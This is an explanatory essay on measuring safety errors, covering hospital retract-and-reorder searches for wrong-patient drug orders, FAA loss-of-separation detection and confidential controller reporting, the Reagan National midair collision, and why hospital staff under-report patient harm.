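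The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and typing the details reduced them by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). The true effects on quickly corrected errors may have been larger, since an identity check should not affect false alarms. If 76% of the events without a check were real errors and the number of false alarms stayed the same, a 40% fall in events would mean that real errors fell by about 52%.

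Later studies used the same outcome to test other changes:

- A newborn intensive care unit replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names that included the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient event were 36% lower afterwards, Columbia University reports. US hospitals must now use distinct names for newborns.
- An emergency department made clinicians re-enter the patient's identity, and near-misses fell by 35% during the eight-week project, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016).
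- In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of an event when the record included the patient's photograph.

None of these three studies randomised clinicians, so other differences may explain part of the effects. A randomised trial, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records in an Electronic Health Record* (2019), tested official advice that clinicians should have only one patient's record open at a time. It assigned 3,356 clinicians, who placed 12.1 million orders, to a limit of either one record or four. The limit of one did not reduce wrong-patient events. This result would have been weak evidence if it had come from a handful of reports, but with so many orders it was good evidence against the advice, which had rested on expert opinion.

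### Wrong doses, routes and frequencies

A quick correction can reveal other mistakes too. Adelman (2022), *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures*, searches for drug orders that a clinician cancels within 30 minutes and then, within the next 10, places again for the same patient with one detail changed. The changed detail indicates the type of error. The team again interviewed clinicians, and repeated most of the tests after the hospitals changed their record software.

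| Detail changed | Events checked | Confirmed errors | Predictive value | Predictive value with the new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 279 | 214 | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Frequency | 118 | 103 | 87.3% | 80.8% |
| Route, such as oral to intravenous | 108 | 92 | 85.2% | 80.0% |
| Regular doses or "as needed" | 51 | 40 | 78.4% | Test unfinished |

The project also aimed to detect orders for the wrong drug. AHRQ's summary lists wrong medication among the errors the new measures identify, but Adelman's report describes the wrong-drug measure as still in progress and gives no confirmation rate.

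The dose figures include only changes of at least 10%, because a smaller change, such as from 29 to 30 units of insulin, may only reflect what the pharmacy has available. A change from 3 to 30 units is probably a correction.

The best time limit also depends on the type of error. For wrong frequencies, a preliminary analysis by Spector and colleagues found that allowing 30 minutes for the cancellation instead of 5 more than doubled the number of events and lowered the predictive value only from 88% to 86%. This would halve the sample a trial needed. For wrong-patient orders, extending both limits to 30 minutes mostly adds false alarms.

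Adelman's team also tried a simpler search for any order that a clinician cancelled within 30 minutes, whether or not a new order followed. Interviews confirmed an error in 260 of 344 cases (75.6%), so the cancellation alone was about as good a sign of an error as the full wrong-patient sequence. The reorder mainly helps to identify what the mistake was. This result may also be relevant to undone actions in the traces of AI agents.

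Clinicians caught 93% of their own confirmed wrong-patient errors. Pharmacists and other colleagues caught a large share of the wrong doses, frequencies and routes. Most of those errors were planning mistakes, such as failing to adjust a dose for the patient's weight, and a doctor who has planned the wrong dose has little reason to recheck it. The number of recorded wrong-dose events therefore depends partly on how quickly pharmacists check orders. If a hospital cut its pharmacy staff, it might record fewer events while more wrong doses reached patients.

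### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The search finds only errors that somebody caught, so its count can rise because clinicians make more errors or because they catch more of them. In the invented figures below, every error either triggers a quick correction or reaches the patient.

| | Errors | Share corrected | Events in the log | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
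| Clinicians make more errors | 1,100 | 90% | 990 | 110 |
| Clinicians catch more errors | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 |

If $E$ is the number of errors and $c$ the share that clinicians correct quickly, the log contains $cE$ events while $(1-c)E$ errors reach patients. We can't calculate $(1-c)E$ from $cE$ alone. The logged count can rise whether the number of errors that reach patients goes up by 10% or halves.

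The same difficulty affects comparisons between hospitals. The lowest rates in NQF's worksheet are 10 to 30 events per 100,000 orders, from one report, and the highest is 163, from a study of five emergency departments. Clinicians in those departments may make more mistakes or notice more of the ones they make. One member of the NQF committee objected that the measure by definition counts errors that clinicians catch, so its connection with errors that reach patients was unclear.

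Randomising clinicians does not fully solve this problem if the trial counts only quick corrections. An identity check might mainly prevent errors that the clinician would have noticed a minute later anyway. The count would then fall sharply, while almost as many wrong orders would reach patients as before.

### Whether near-misses track harm

The case for using near-misses as a stand-in for harm is that both start from the same failures. On this view, when an interrupted doctor orders a drug for the wrong patient, whether it becomes a near-miss or an adverse event depends only on whether someone catches the mistake in time. The developers' submission to NQF cites a 1995 study by Bates and colleagues in which 247 adverse drug events and 194 near-misses had similar underlying causes. It also cites a 1998 study in which electronic ordering reduced both serious errors and near-misses.

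Some of the mistakes that clinicians caught were serious. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) cites severity ratings from the Montefiore study, which classed 166 of the 5,246 wrong-patient orders as life-threatening, 359 as serious and 1,274 as clinically significant. Together these make up about a third of the total.

The objection to using near-misses to track harm is that similar causes are not enough. Clinicians must also catch a steady share of their errors, and the errors they catch must resemble the ones they miss, which may not be the case. For example, a doctor who returns from an interruption may well notice the wrong name at the top of the screen. But if she has confused two patients in her own mind, the name won't alert her, and her order is more likely to stand.

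*Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* (Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues, 2023) examined 293,039 orders for imaging that used radiation, placed in one health system during 2019. The retract-and-reorder search found 148 near-misses. In another three cases, the wrong patient received radiation, so about 2% of the known errors reached a patient.

The ratio is very uncertain because it depends on only three cases. Given chance variation in that number alone, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 240 near-misses for each error that reached a patient. The three cases also came from New York State's incident reporting system, so the ratio is too high if staff failed to report any others. If they reported only half, the true ratio would be about 25. False alarms among the 148 would lower it further. Some errors would appear in neither count, such as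 an order that a radiographer questioned an hour later.

Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues conclude that their result supports using near-misses as an outcome for testing preventive measures. The result shows how much more common near-misses are, but a ratio from one health system in one year cannot show whether harm falls when near-misses fall. To test that, researchers would need to compare near-misses and harm across many hospitals or over many years.

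Directly measuring the errors that reach patients would take far longer than counting near-misses. A standard sample-size calculation shows that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction needs roughly 80 such errors in the group without the new check. This health system has three a year, so with half the orders in that group, the trial would take more than 50 years. This is a good practical reason to count near-misses. The count is most convincing when a change should make the original mistake less likely without affecting how well people catch it. Distinct names for newborns may not meet this condition, since a clearer name also makes a mistake easier to notice.

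### Orders abandoned before signing

If a clinician notices a mistake before signing the order, there is nothing to cancel, so the retract-and-reorder search misses it. Lambert's team also searched for these earlier corrections in a study of alerts at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago and NewYork-Presbyterian. The alert appeared when a clinician selected a drug and the patient's record listed no condition that the drug would treat. It prompted the clinician to add one. The researchers expected this to also make clinicians consider whether they had the right drug and the right patient.

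The study used two patterns to detect wrong-patient errors. In the first, a clinician signed an order, cancelled it and ordered the same drug for another patient. In the second, called abandon-and-reorder, the clinician selected a drug but never signed the order, then ordered the drug for a different patient within 10 minutes. To detect wrong-drug errors, the study used a switch to a drug with a similar name for the same patient. In each case, an event counted only if nobody ordered the original drug for the original patient within 24 hours.

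The main analysis compared 33 weeks before the alerts with 65 weeks after. Abandoned wrong-patient orders rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000, and abandoned wrong-drug orders rose from 280 to 373. Wrong-patient retractions did not change significantly. Wrong-drug retractions did not change immediately either, but began to trend slightly downwards after the alerts started.

Lambert interprets the increase in abandoned orders as an improvement in safety, because each one is an error that the clinician caught. In the Montefiore trial, a fall in corrections counted as success. Both interpretations can be right, since Montefiore's identity checks were meant to prevent errors and Lambert's alerts were meant to help clinicians notice them. But a rise or fall in the count does not show whether errors were prevented or noticed.

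An alert could also increase abandoned orders without catching any errors. A doctor prescribing vitamin D to several patients might give up on one order because the alert is annoying, then prescribe it to the next patient. The 24-hour rule excludes this case only if somebody prescribes vitamin D to the first patient later that day. A program classified the events, and Lambert acknowledges having no direct evidence of what the prescribers were thinking.

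The lack of change in retractions is also weak evidence. At one NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, a technical fault kept the software from properly recording when clinicians selected a drug, so the team had no usable data on abandoned orders there. To include that hospital in the retraction analysis, the team had to count all completed orders for the study drugs. Only about one in eight of those orders had triggered an alert. Wrong-patient retractions started at about 13 per 100,000 orders. If they were spread evenly across orders with and without alerts, eliminating every retraction on the orders with alerts would have lowered the overall rate by less than 2 per 100,000, which was too little for the study to detect.

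If a hospital had counted only retractions, it would probably have concluded that the alerts had no effect on errors. If it had counted abandoned orders and treated each as a sign of trouble, it would have concluded that the alerts made ordering less safe, though Lambert concluded from the same abandoned orders that ordering had become safer. Telephoning the clinicians, as the Montefiore researchers did, would show how many of the abandoned orders were real mistakes, but a hospital would need to count the wrong orders that went through to find out whether patients were safer.

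## Air traffic control, where both systems run side by side

In air traffic control, the rule is often a minimum distance between aircraft, so software can find a breach (a loss of separation) by measuring radar tracks. By contrast, a program that looks for wrong-patient orders has to infer the mistake from what the clinician did next. US air traffic controllers can also file confidential reports about the same traffic that the software monitors.

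Even a numerical rule is easy to get wrong. The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board), which investigates US aviation accidents, described an encounter near Reagan National Airport in Washington between a helicopter and an airliner that passed about 0.82 nautical miles and 700 feet apart. The rule there required aircraft to be 1.5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, so 700 feet was enough. Airways, an aviation magazine, noted that a widely carried Reuters account replaced "or" with "and", which made the encounter look like a breach. The same mistake in detection software would cause a false alarm every time two aircraft met only the vertical requirement.

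The rule also has exceptions that radar does not record. Under visual separation, a pilot who can see the other aircraft may, with the controller's permission, take responsibility for staying clear of it. The two aircraft may then legally fly much closer together. A reviewer has to listen to the radio recordings to find out whether visual separation was in use.

### How radar tracks become alerts

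The US detector for the airspace around airports is the Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP). It covers control towers and the approach facilities that guide aircraft within about 40 miles of an airport. En-route centres, which handle aircraft at high altitude, had their own detector for years before that. The FAA's *Air Traffic Organization Quality Assurance Program (QAP)* (2012), an order to its air traffic staff, sets out what happens after an alert:

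1. The software files the alert in a national database without anyone having to report it.
2. Safety staff check it against the radar and voice recordings.
3. For each pair of radar readings, they calculate how much of the required separation remained, and they pick out the worst moment.
4. They take the larger of the horizontal and vertical percentages at that moment. If it is below 66%, a panel that includes controllers and a pilot studies the event and may interview the people involved.

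To find the worst moment, the FAA combines the two distances into one score. Its figures fit the following formula, where $h$ and $v$ are the actual horizontal and vertical distances and $H$ and $V$ are the required ones:

$$C = \sqrt{\left(\frac{h}{H}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{v}{V}\right)^2}$$

In the FAA's example, the rule requires 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the aircraft are 2.3 miles and 800 feet apart. They have kept 77% of the required horizontal distance and 80% of the vertical, so the score is about 1.1, compared with 1.41 for full separation on both. Because the larger percentage is 80%, the event counts as a loss of separation but does not go to the panel.

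The 66% threshold can miss some very close encounters. Suppose one pair of aircraft comes within 1.8 miles horizontally and 600 feet vertically, and another within 0.3 miles and 700 feet. Only the first pair goes to the panel, because it kept just 60% of the required separation in both directions. The second pair is excluded because it kept 70% of the required vertical separation, although those aircraft were much nearer to each other and had a lower score (0.71 compared with 0.85).

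### What controllers report in confidence

The Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) began in 2008 and reached all US air traffic facilities by October 2010. A controller files a report online, and analysts remove names and link reports about the same event. A committee of three, from FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight office, then decides by consensus whether to accept the report. If it does, the FAA cannot discipline the controller over the event. The programme excludes gross negligence and illegal activity.

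Reporting rose a lot after this protection was introduced. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, gives figures from the older confidential scheme that NASA runs for all of aviation. Between 2001 and 2011, controllers sent it at most 1,689 reports directly in any one year. In 2010, it received copies of 8,474 ATSAP reports.

Many of these reports describe hazards that no measurement of distance would reveal. In 2011, controllers' reports led NASA to issue alerts about 23 problems. These problems included navigation points with similar-sounding names, altitude data missing from radar displays, and false alarms from a warning system for airport runways and taxiways. After reports from a Chicago facility showed that staff were having trouble communicating that construction had shortened a runway, the FAA issued an order that corrected the problem nationwide.

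Confidentiality also made the reports harder to use. *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), an audit of the FAA by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that about half of the reports about events described events missing from the FAA's official incident database. The committees did not check these reports, because asking the facility about an event would have identified the controller to his or her managers. When one manager asked for data on his facility's errors, the programme removed so many times and working positions that he could not analyse the errors.

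There were 5,279 of these "unknown" reports in fiscal year 2011, when the FAA officially counted 1,895 errors by controllers. The two figures are not directly comparable, since some reports concerned other kinds of event and several controllers may have reported the same event. The label was also sometimes wrong. In 4 of the 70 unknown reports the auditors sampled, the controller mentioned discussing the event with a supervisor.

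### Flight recorders at the airlines

Airlines also search their own logs, a practice called flight-data monitoring. Software compares an aircraft's recorded data with set limits, such as the maximum altitude on a route, and flags flights that exceed them. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, used its programme to count how often the cockpit collision-avoidance system had issued commands to climb or descend.

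Few people see the results in detail. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how PSA's working groups reviewed the data and invited the local FAA office to their safety meetings. PSA also sent data to the national Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, where a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and gives participants combined figures. More than 250 organisations, including 45 airlines, took part in 2024. PSA's data took three to six months to appear, and ASIAS does not evaluate individual events.

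### Whether errors rose or only reporting did

The FAA's count of operational errors, meaning losses of separation caused by controllers, rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the increase mostly to better reporting through ATSAP and TARP. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) tested this explanation.

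The en-route centres had used automatic detection full-time for many years, so a new willingness to report should have made little difference there. Yet the auditors found that the centres' errors rose by 39%. They also found that 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California, where a waiver had allowed aircraft landing simultaneously to fly closer together than normal. The FAA's oversight office revoked the waiver as unsafe and reclassified landings made under it as errors.

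The auditors' figures also let us separate the other facilities from the centres. The last two columns and the middle two rows are calculated from the auditors' totals.

| | 2009 | 2010 | Increase | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-route centres | 353 | 489 | 136 | 39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 517 | 59% |
| All other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | 370 | 42% |
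| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | 653 | 53% |

Without the reclassified landings, errors rose by 42% at the other facilities, about the same as at the centres. If better reporting had caused most of the increase, errors should have risen much more at the facilities that depended on reports.

This supports the auditors' conclusion that part of the rise was real, but it doesn't show how large that part was. The auditors noted that better replay tools had made it easier to confirm errors, and that the FAA had become stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot who repeated an instruction wrongly. Either change could have raised the count at the centres too. More traffic is an unlikely explanation, because the rate of the more serious errors also rose, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations.

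Classification decisions could also lower the count. The 2011 total of 1,895 was almost unchanged from the year before, but it left out 157 take-offs and landings at Charlotte, North Carolina, made while a disabled airliner was parked partly inside the runway's protected area. The FAA first classed them as runway incursions, then decided they were not events at all. Counting them would have raised the total by about 8%.

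### Who reviews the alerts

Before TARP, nearly 300 facilities relied entirely on controllers and supervisors to report their own errors. An investigation published in 2005 found that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth approach facility had underreported errors for seven years. A second, in 2008, found that managers there had deliberately recorded controllers' errors as pilots' mistakes or as "non-events".

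Automatic detection alone would not have solved this problem, because managers at the facility could have dismissed the alerts too. In January 2012, the FAA therefore moved investigations from the facilities to three regional offices. The regional reviewers had less reason to protect a facility's record, but they knew less about its airspace. Managers at 15 of the 25 facilities the auditors visited doubted that the regional offices had enough staff or local knowledge.

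The three offices had a total of 16 investigators, whereas at least 300 people had previously investigated errors, full-time or part-time. The FAA estimated that reviewing the data from every facility with TARP would add 600 to 900 reports a day. Each investigator would have to review 38 to 56 of these a day, which allows 9 to 13 minutes per report in an eight-hour day. Jha and colleagues' hospital reviewers probably spent a similar amount of time on each alert, but the FAA's investigators also had to obtain and replay radio recordings, and many could not yet do so remotely.

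The regional offices investigated an alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required separation. Staff at the facilities objected to limits of this kind. They argued that if only the cockpit collision-avoidance system keeps two converging aircraft from crashing, the event is serious even if they end up fairly far apart, because the controller made the same error and the distance shows only how well that system worked.

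The auditors also asked the FAA to add losses of separation from ATSAP reports to its official count. The FAA refused, citing legal problems and saying that TARP already captured the vast majority of losses and gave it ten times as much data as before. The auditors replied that the FAA was assuming the two sources overlapped almost completely without having compared them. Some facilities, such as those in Honolulu and San Juan, had equipment that did not work with TARP.

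The FAA's assumption is more plausible in air traffic control than it would be in a hospital, because radar should detect most losses of separation that a controller could report. But in Jha and colleagues' hospital study, staff reported 23 events, 20 of which neither of the other two methods detected. ATSAP's analysts already handled the confidential reports, so the FAA could have tested its assumption by having them match a sample of the reports with TARP alerts.

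### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet, and they had twice said they could see it and asked to use visual separation. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew were unaware of the coming collision.

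Close encounters between helicopters and airliners had been common there. Michigan Public (2025) reported early NTSB figures showing 15,214 such encounters in 944,179 commercial operations from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 16 for every 1,000 take-offs and landings. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

The NTSB's full analysis, which its chair gave to Congress, shows that these numbers came from automatic data (Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*), although some accounts, such as Fear of Landing's *Intolerable Risk*, attribute them to a reporting programme. The FAA's Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) software searches aircraft positions for risky encounters. For the same 39 months, ARIA recorded an average of 390 encounters a month in which an airplane and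 a helicopter came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Multiplying 390 by 39 gives 15,210, which matches the early figure apart from rounding.

The confusion may arise partly because the NTSB's analysis also happens to mention 85 voluntary reports of close calls, which airline pilots filed between February 2020 and October 2024. These are separate from the 85 closest encounters, which ARIA measured over a different period.

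The number of "close calls" depends heavily on the definition. The figures in this table cover different periods, and those for the closest ARIA encounters and the pilots' reports are calculated from the totals.

| What counts as an event | Source | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | ARIA | 390 |
| Within 1,000 feet of each other, on Routes 1 and 4 | Radar analysis | 65.6 |
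| Collision-avoidance system orders a pilot to climb or descend | Ground receivers | 15 |
| Within 500 feet of each other, on Routes 1 and 4 | Radar analysis | 5.6 |
| Within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | ARIA | 2.2 |
| Airline pilot reports a close call | Voluntary reports | 1.5 |

ARIA recorded about 260 times as many encounters as the pilots reported. In many of these encounters, a helicopter pilot was probably watching the airliner and staying clear of it, as the rules allowed, so the gap doesn't show how many dangerous events went unreported. Pilots filed 1.5 reports a month, which is much closer to the 2.2 encounters a month at the shortest distances. Nobody appears to have matched the reports with the encounters, so it is unclear how many of the closest ones pilots reported.

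The reports also contained information that the position data did not. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) notes that the reports described complex airspace, poor radio communication and problems that arose when one controller handled both helicopters and airliners. All of these were present on the night of the accident. The reports also described helicopters flying too high, which the radar data confirmed. On Route 4, 49% of helicopters had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

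### Why neither the data nor the warnings led to action

The FAA's reviewers judged ARIA's alerts largely by whether anyone had broken a rule. Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA produced 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport. The reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The reviewers did not normally look at voluntary reports. An FAA safety manager acknowledged that reviewers differed in how they judged the possibility of a collision.

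Most encounters probably never reached a reviewer. The 874 preliminary reports amount to about 24 a month, while ARIA recorded 390 encounters a month between airplanes and helicopters. Even if each report had concerned a different one of these encounters, the reports would have covered only about 6% of them. In 2022 the FAA began a process for studying patterns across many encounters, but it stopped after three months to revise the process and had not put the new version into use nationwide by the time of the NTSB's final report.

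Checking for broken rules was a poor way to find this hazard because the rules themselves allowed it. A helicopter flying over the east bank at exactly 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33, and with visual separation, both crews could be complying fully. The FAA required a yearly review of helicopter routes, which might have revealed the problem, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had carried out these reviews at Reagan National.

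Other organisations had only part of the information:

- ASIAS found some risk near two bridges from the collision-avoidance orders that aircraft had recorded. But the system does not issue those orders below 900 feet, so this method could not detect conflicts close to the runway.
- PSA Airlines had its pilots' reports and its own flight data, but not the radar or ARIA measurements of how close aircraft were coming.
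- The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident, though the NTSB found that they generally felt free to raise concerns.
- Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

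Controllers at the airport had identified the danger without any of these systems. After a near-collision in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area, a working group at the tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Members recalled that the FAA did not explain why it did neither. The group also proposed marking danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA rejected this because "hotspots" were for ground movements and did not belong on that type of chart.

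Staff at the airport also filed 520 reports through ATSAP, the confidential programme, between January 2011 and August 2023. Some FAA staff told the NTSB that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, but in this case the warning had reached people who could have acted on it. The NTSB found that the causes included the FAA's failure to evaluate "available data" and to act on recommendations to reduce the collision risk, Skores reported for CNN.

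Automatic detection also failed to prevent the accident in its final seconds. A conflict alert sounded in the tower about 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller contacted the helicopter about 6 seconds later. He asked whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but a brief radio transmission from the helicopter blocked most of that instruction. Such alerts were common at the tower. The NTSB cites a 2007 study of 607 conflict alerts at US facilities, in which an estimated 81% to 87% gave the controller no useful information. A controller who hears many of these nuisance alerts may respond less well to a real one.

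### What the FAA has changed

The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the accident, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It later removed the rest of the route and adjusted others to keep helicopters away from airliners. It also reduced the number of arrivals allowed each hour.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a Senate subcommittee in 2026 that the problem had been the FAA's failure to act on data it already had (Bedford, in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator, Hearing Before The U.S. Senate Committee*). He said the FAA had since examined traffic at airports across the country and found that it relied too heavily on visual separation. In March 2026, the agency stopped controllers from using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around busy airports and required them to keep the aircraft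 a defined distance apart on radar.

This change also makes automatic detection more useful, because software can now compare the distance between a helicopter and an airliner with a fixed minimum. Under visual separation, whether a short distance was legal depended on what the pilots had said they could see.

The NTSB had asked for more, including a standard definition of a close encounter and a public database of these encounters. In February 2026, Homendy said that the FAA had begun to evaluate its data but still had no simple definition of a close call (FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA*). In September, the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations "unacceptable", according to the aviation news site AVweb. A later study by the National Academies also found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to identify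 new hazards or to check whether its corrections worked (AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

### Learning from a system in use

Records from a working system can reveal failures that a test of the detector alone would miss. ARIA might have performed very well on a test of how accurately it found encounters within a given distance, but that test would not have shown that reviewers were checking mainly for compliance, or that the FAA would reject the tower's proposals.

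These records are much less useful for judging how well a detector predicts accidents. At 390 encounters a month, about 15,600 occurred between October 2021 and January 2025, and one ended in a collision. Given the role of chance in a single accident, the underlying risk per encounter could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 600,000. Even that range may be misleading, because the NTSB examined this airport only after the collision. To find out whether its encounters were an unusually strong warning, investigators would need the same measurements from airports that had no accident. The FAA later analysed helicopter routes at other airports, but it left Reagan National out of that analysis.

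These records also cannot show whether automatic detection has made flying safer, because the FAA introduced it everywhere rather than at randomly chosen facilities, and changed its reporting rules, investigators and definitions at around the same time. The ban on visual separation will similarly complicate comparisons of the years before and after 2026. Encounters that were legal before the ban now count as losses of separation, so the official count could rise even if helicopters keep farther away from airliners, much as it rose when the Southern California waiver ended. Comparing the measured distances would avoid this problem.

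## Why people report, why they do not, and what a report adds

Controllers at Reagan National reported the danger, and the FAA did not act. In hospitals, reporting usually fails at an earlier step, because staff never report most of the harm to patients.

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits the department's programmes, has measured this twice. Each time, reviewers read the records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, and listed the events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked each hospital whether its own systems had captured those events.

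HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, covered patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals gave information on 266 harm events, and had not captured 49% of them in any incident reporting or surveillance system. HHS OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The share captured was therefore between 35% and 51%. HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that hospitals had missed 86%.

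| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Events captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Events investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Events that led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

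The 86% and 49% figures measure different things, because the 2025 study also counted events that hospitals had found by other means. Record review flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Much of the fall may therefore come from hospitals searching for events, and their staff may report little more than they did in 2008.

Severity made no clear difference to whether staff reported an event in either study. In the 2012 study, staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding in patients on blood thinners. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. Hospitals train staff to report falls, and a fall happens at a definite moment that someone can describe.

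### What staff count as harm

In the 2025 study, staff most often missed events because they did not consider them harm (46% of missed events). They saw them as known complications or side effects that were part of normal care. Another 18% were of a kind that the hospital did not routinely record. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives this figure as 16% and adds that for 20% of missed events, staff could not tell the harm apart from the patient's underlying disease. Hospitals said that only 8% of missed events were ones their systems should have caught.

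The 2012 study had similar results. According to hospital administrators, 62% of all events went unreported because staff did not recognise them as reportable. The reasons they gave included the absence of any visible error (12%), an expected side effect (12%) and a type of event that happens often (8%). The other unreported events, 25% of the total, were of kinds that staff usually do report. If staff had reported all of those, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to only 38%.

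These reasons came from administrators about two years after the events, not from the nurses and doctors who could have reported them. Administrators may also find it easier to say that staff misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid. The figures are better evidence of how hospitals define harm than of why staff did not report it.

Unclear definitions also hinder automatic detection. Suppose a program flags bleeding in patients on blood thinners at two hospitals. A reviewer at the first hospital dismisses the alert because bleeding is a known side effect, while a reviewer at the second confirms it as an adverse event. The program then has a lower predictive value at the first hospital, although it found the same thing at both. Reviewers must also distinguish harm caused by care from the effects of disease, since an abnormal blood test can be a sign of either.

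HHS OIG recommended that AHRQ and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) work towards shared definitions and a common classification of harm. Both agencies agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

Hospitals can still fail to report events when reporting is compulsory. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body. Hospitals had reported 5 of the 15. One hospital did not report a *C. difficile* infection because staff believed that the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, but the hospitals already knew about these events, so a failure to notice them cannot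 explain the missing reports.

### Time, blame and lack of feedback

Some people recognise an event as reportable but still do not report it. The administrators in the 2012 study suspected that staff either lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that nurses fear punishment and doubt that a report will change anything.

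The fear has some basis, since Seferian and colleagues note that reports sometimes lead to discipline. Staff can also use reports against each other. *Sick Children Crying for Help*, a commentary on a study of reports about children's care, notes that the reports often gave "failure to follow protocol" as a cause. It asks whether some of them resembled the notes supervisors write for an employee's personnel file.

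Staff who doubt that reporting does any good also have some reason to. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* quotes a midwife describing a colleague who discovered that somebody had thrown her incident form in the bin. That is one anecdote, but reports can also go unanswered when managers want to respond. In *Acting between guidelines and reality*, an interview study, first-line managers said they wanted to give every reporter written feedback but received too many reports, so they left the minor ones unattended. A campaign for more reports can therefore undermine itself unless the hospital also adds people to answer them.

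Another reason near-misses go unreported is that the person who notices one can often fix it immediately. *Fix and forget or fix and report* gives the example of a practitioner who is about to give a drug and sees that the dose is far too high. She can have the dose corrected and carry on working, or she can also write a report. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* cites research in which health workers usually did not report problems they could fix. The wrong-patient search relies on these fixes, which helps to explain why it finds so many more events than reporting does.

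Doctors file fewer reports than nurses, who filed 31 of the 40 in HHS OIG's 2012 sample. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, which surveyed surgeons and surgical trainees, calls the lack of physician engagement a critical weakness of hospital reporting. A hospital that relies on reports will learn more about errors in giving drugs, which nurses see, than about errors in diagnosis or surgery. In the 2025 study, 73% of the missed events came from surgery or other procedures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

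### Attempts to raise reporting

Seferian and colleagues designed their programme, the SAFE Loop, around these barriers. It adds the following steps to a hospital's existing reporting system:

1. Nurses on a unit suggest medication problems that worry them, and the unit's leaders choose one as the target.
2. The nurses take an online course on writing more useful reports. It asks them to favour near-misses and to describe conditions such as equipment, staffing and interruptions.
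3. For about three months, the team reminds them at shift changes to report the target problem.
4. Investigators read the reports and interview nurses for 10 to 15 minutes each.
5. The unit's leaders draw up a plan to reduce the problem, and the team tells the nurses what it found and what will change.

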